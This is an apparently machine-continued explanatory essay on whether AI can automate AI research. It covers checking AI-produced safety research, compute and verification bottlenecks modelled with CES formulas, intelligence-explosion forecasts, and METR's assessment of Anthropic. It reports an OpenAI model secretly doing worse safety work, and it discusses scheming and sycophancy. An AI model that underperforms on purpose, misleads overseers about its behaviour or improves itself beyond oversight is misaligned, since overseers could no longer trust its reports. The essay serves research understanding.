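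An AI judge could reduce the human work that debate requires. Cooper and colleagues showed a model a rubric and several arguments that experts had rated, then had it rate a new argument that another model had written against a position. Its ratings were fairly accurate. But the method relied on experts to rate the examples, and a new area of research may have few experts who could do that.

### Why safety research may be harder to check

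In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that such methods could help average online crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. People checking the work of a far more capable AI system may be in a similar position.

He therefore separates evaluating research from evaluating the process that produced it. People can evaluate the research by reading it, with or without AI help. To evaluate the process, they can study how the AI system behaves on tasks where they can check its answers, or look inside the system for signs of how it reaches them. They then have to judge whether it will be as careful and honest on tasks they can't check. Patients do something like this when they choose a surgeon by track record.

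A track record is much less informative if an AI system behaves well only where people can check. Carlsmith thinks behavioral tests could be extremely powerful if researchers can rule out scheming, which includes an AI deliberately misleading people about how it will behave elsewhere. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

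Safety research can also be harder to check even when the AI is doing its best. Carlsmith compares it with "number-go-up" work, where researchers try to raise a benchmark score and can see whether they did. He is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs. Conceptual research, such as an argument about how a future system might go wrong, often can't be checked in either way, so people could accept a persuasive but mistaken argument for a long time.

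Some safety problems can be scored. Anthropic has studied ten alignment failures in AI models and defined a specific behavior to penalize for each. For sycophancy, the behavior is agreeing with a user's stated belief instead of telling the truth. Agents can try to lower such a score much as they would try to raise a benchmark score. But even if a small model stops doing this in tests, researchers may learn little about whether a far more capable model can be trusted with real power.

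No experiment can safely settle that question directly. As Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), developers can't put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal.

Combining many substitutes helps less than it seems to, because they can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an AI reviewer catches a third of serious errors, as Anthropic's did with past bugs. Three such reviewers would together catch about 70% if each missed errors independently, but still only a third if they all missed the same ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in automated safety research to be correlated, partly because the agents share weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior.

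Carlsmith proposes starting with the research that people can check and using it to improve oversight of the rest. Experiments on debate, for example, could show when an AI judge is trustworthy before anyone relies on it for conceptual work. This approach takes time, while a company can already use AI to check whether a change made training faster. If companies automate whatever is easiest to check, their work on capabilities will probably speed up more than their work on safety.

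## The case that computing power or research taste will limit progress first

Even if AI could check all of its own research, it would still have to run the experiments. Training a model to see whether an idea works takes computing power, and a company that gains a million AI researchers overnight still has the same number of chips. The new researchers also have to choose good experiments, or they will waste that computing power on bad ideas.

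The economist William Baumol described the general problem in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces many times as much. Musicians' pay has to keep up with factory pay, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. When an economy needs two things that can't easily replace each other, growth comes to depend on the one that improves more slowly.

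Amdahl's law leads to a similar conclusion, but it assumes that extra work on one step can't replace work on another. Economists allow for partial replacement. For example, a researcher who thinks for a week may realize that a small experiment will answer the question as well as a large one. The dispute is over how much computing power this kind of thinking can save.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

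Economists often describe such trade-offs with this formula:

Y = [a·C^r + (1−a)·L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, C is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labor, from people and AI together. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much computing power matters compared with labor. The exponent r measures how easily one can replace the other. At r = 1, they are interchangeable. At r = 0, economists use a simpler version called Cobb-Douglas, Y = C^a·L^(1−a). When r is negative, they are complements, and the lower r is, the more output depends on whichever is scarcer.

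Set today's computing power and labor to 1, so that output is also 1, and let a be 0.5. Now keep computing power fixed and add labor. If r is negative, L^r shrinks toward zero, and output approaches a^(1/r) but never passes it:

| r | Output with 10 times the labor | With 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | none |

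Ten times the labor gives fairly similar results even though the ceilings are far apart, so a company could see AI speed up its research for quite a while without learning where the ceiling is.

The ceiling also depends on a, the weight on computing power. If labor is the scarcer input today, a should be lower, and at a = 0.2 the ceiling for r = −0.5 rises from 4 to 25. A lower weight may be realistic, because AI companies have expanded their computing power much faster than their staff.

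Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using the balance between the two at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, this means the two replace each other easily. The estimate corresponds to an r of about 0.6, which means that limited computing power would put no ceiling on progress.

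But the best models also grew, so an experiment at close to their size took more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated that experiments and labor were nearly perfect complements, which would mean that extra labor achieves almost nothing without more experiments. The data can't show which version is right, because there were only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024.

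### Human checking as the scarce input

The formula also works with hours of human checking in place of computing power. If those hours stay fixed and r is −0.5, unlimited AI labor can at most quadruple output.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats human checking as the main constraint on a whole economy of AI agents. In the model, agents' work adds to useful output only to the extent that people can verify it. The model uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, so more verified work always raises output. But as agents take on longer and riskier tasks, people can afford to verify a smaller share of the work.

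The cost of a check in this model depends on the expert's pay and experience and on how long a mistake takes to show up. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to show. Experienced people check faster but are paid more. If their pay rises faster than their speed, checking suffers from what Catalini and colleagues call "verification cost disease", which is similar to Baumol's cost disease. They also expect the supply of experts to shrink, because AI is taking over the junior work in which people used to gain expertise.

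They don't expect a shortage of checking to stop companies. A firm that deploys unverified work keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk, so total output can keep rising while the checked share of it falls.

Their conclusion that checking is scarce depends partly on how they define checking. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a unit test, they count it as ordinary work that agents can perform. Only the checks that machines can't do still count as checking, and we can't use the model to estimate how many of those there are in AI research.

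Some evidence counts against a strict ceiling. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, starts from the eightfold rise in code merged per person at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code were useless without a matching amount of other work, code output could at most have doubled, however fast coding became, because the other work would have taken up all their time. Since the rise was much larger, Kwa concludes that r between coding and other research work is probably no lower than −1. This estimate depends on the code count, which may overstate useful output because AI may write longer code than people do, or code that hardly anyone needs. The "other work" also includes much more than checking.

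### Would limited computing power stop an intelligence explosion?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software ever faster without needing more hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from their colleagues at the research organization Forethought, counts the shortage of computing power among the strongest objections.

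In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought also published interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined that each employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which makes 900 times the labor. Most said the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. One said experiments were already waiting in a queue for computing power.

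They still expected progress to be 2 to 20 times faster. With more labor, a company could design each experiment more carefully, stop failing runs early and catch subtle bugs. It could also put more effort into work that needs little computing power, such as improving prompts and software for agents. Small experiments would help less, because some methods work only on large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which may improve GPT-3 but do nothing for GPT-2.

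In the formula with equal weights, a twofold speedup from 900 times the labor implies an r of about −1, and a twentyfold speedup implies an r of about −0.07. The five experts therefore disagreed widely about how much extra labor would speed up progress, though all of them knew the work well. They gave their views in March 2024, and Forethought found them through its own contacts, so they may expect faster progress than most researchers do.

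Some past progress in algorithms may have come from methods that work only at large scale, and such progress wouldn't continue if computing power stopped growing. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but only slightly. Davidson's guess is that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time. Davidson wants the companies to publish the data that would test this.

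Forethought's models don't obviously include human checking. Davidson and Houlden modeled how quick and how big a software intelligence explosion would be, using four main parameters: the initial speedup from automated researchers, the returns to software research, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to parallel labor. They assume that AI has already fully automated AI R&D, so the AI presumably checks its own results. If people still had to check them, the initial speedup would be smaller.

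*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) comes closer to the problem of checking. In its model, only people can do some research tasks, and the share of these tasks shrinks as AI improves. The tasks are complements, so progress depends heavily on how fast AI takes over the last of them. Checking could well be one of those last tasks. The model leaves out any limit from experiments.

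### Epoch AI and the limits of parallel work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, considered a software-only explosion possible but somewhat unlikely. They expected better algorithms to be a poor replacement for more data and computing power, and they expected ideas to become rapidly harder to find.

Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, is more open to an explosion but sees another obstacle. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that standard growth models let research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. But no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, build it and test it, probably several times.

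More chips let a company run more AI experiments side by side, but they don't make any single experiment finish sooner, because training is partly a sequence of computations that each need the result of the one before. Suppose developing a new method takes ten rounds of experiments, each lasting three days and depending on the last. The work will take 30 days whether ten agents do it or a million. Slow checking matters most when the next step has to wait for it. If someone spends three days checking each round before the next begins, the same work will take 60 days.

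The other difficulty is coordinating the agents. A million agents are useful only if they try different things and learn from one another. AI agents can share code and logs instantly, but copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Whether this prevents a technological explosion depends on how fast the tools for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If they fall behind, the explosion is slower, and if they fall far enough behind, growth may speed up once without accelerating indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automated R&D will probably produce an explosion. Nobody has measured the limit properly. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed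 time to see when the extra agents start to duplicate work.

### Choosing experiments and judging results

If computing power limits the number of experiments, a company's progress depends heavily on which ones it runs. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, treats research taste as the amount of progress a researcher gets from each experiment, so a company whose taste doubles makes twice as much progress with the same chips. According to Kwa, the group models labor and computing power with something similar to the Cobb-Douglas version, which has no ceiling.

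This definition combines the skill of guessing whether an experiment will be worth running with the skill of judging afterward whether the result is real and what it means. Researchers who choose a good experiment but misread the result gain little from it, so in a model like this, bad checking looks the same as bad taste.

Research taste and checking also affect each other. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas, of which 5 work, and a bad idea appears to work 5% of the time. The company will get about ten promising results, half of them false. If better taste raises the number of working ideas to 20, it will get 24 promising results, only 4 of them false. Checkers then have more results to examine, but most of those results are right.

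Bad checking can also worsen research taste, because researchers learn what to try next from what worked before. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues dropped ideas after tests that were too small to judge them, so anyone relying on those tests would have learned the wrong lesson.

It isn't clear how much research taste can improve. One researcher interviewed by Forethought thought that many people already choose experiments well, and that noisy data limit how good anyone can become. Another thought that a few experiments account for most of the value, so a company that could pick those more often would gain a lot. This would probably be hard for current AI, because models still do poorly on METR's tests of judgment.

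A more recent AI Futures Project paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), roughly estimates that limiting companies to using 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Larsen and Dean evidently expect the explosion to come soon enough for a year's delay to matter, and limited computing power to slow it without stopping it.

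### What AI companies say

Company leaders have discussed imposing limits on themselves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company agree not to pass certain levels of capability until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. One measure of capability would be pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before later training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool, although it doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. He sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it, but agrees with the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development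 amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to slow down.

Under Pachocki's proposal, checking would determine the pace of progress because companies had decided it should. But they would mainly check how their models behave, so a company could meet that standard with a backlog of unchecked research results.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

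METR's November assessment is the best available test of these arguments, since its staff saw internal data. They estimated that Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz puts this doubling several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline.

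METR credited most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause it. So a shortage of computing power hadn't stopped AI from speeding up research at Anthropic. But a doubling is possible, or very nearly possible, in every row of the table above, so this acceleration is little evidence of where a ceiling might be.

Cotra calculates how much more labor it would take to double overall progress if computing didn't speed up. A model's power depends on the computing used to train it and the quality of its algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experiments are equally important and r is 0, labor must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises this to about ten times, because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's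 staff informally put the figure at about 12.

At r = 0, a gain of 2.5 times takes about six times the labor. At r = −0.5, it takes 14 times. At r = −1, no amount of labor is enough, because the gain cannot exceed 2 times. If Cotra is right about the algorithms, labor and experiments are probably not complements as strong as r = −1 implies, at least with equal weights. METR's lower figure of 1.3 would leave the question open.

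By the same reasoning, if researchers really get through their work ten times faster, the human checking that AI hasn't sped up took at most about a tenth of their time before. Either checking was always a small part of the job or AI already does much of it. Researchers could also be checking less, which would produce the same speedup until the mistakes they missed slowed them down.

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where a machine can usually score the answer and checking is least likely to cause delays. Bot Mutiny notes that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

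METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck is the most direct evidence on the question, but because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell whether METR looked at checking at all. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
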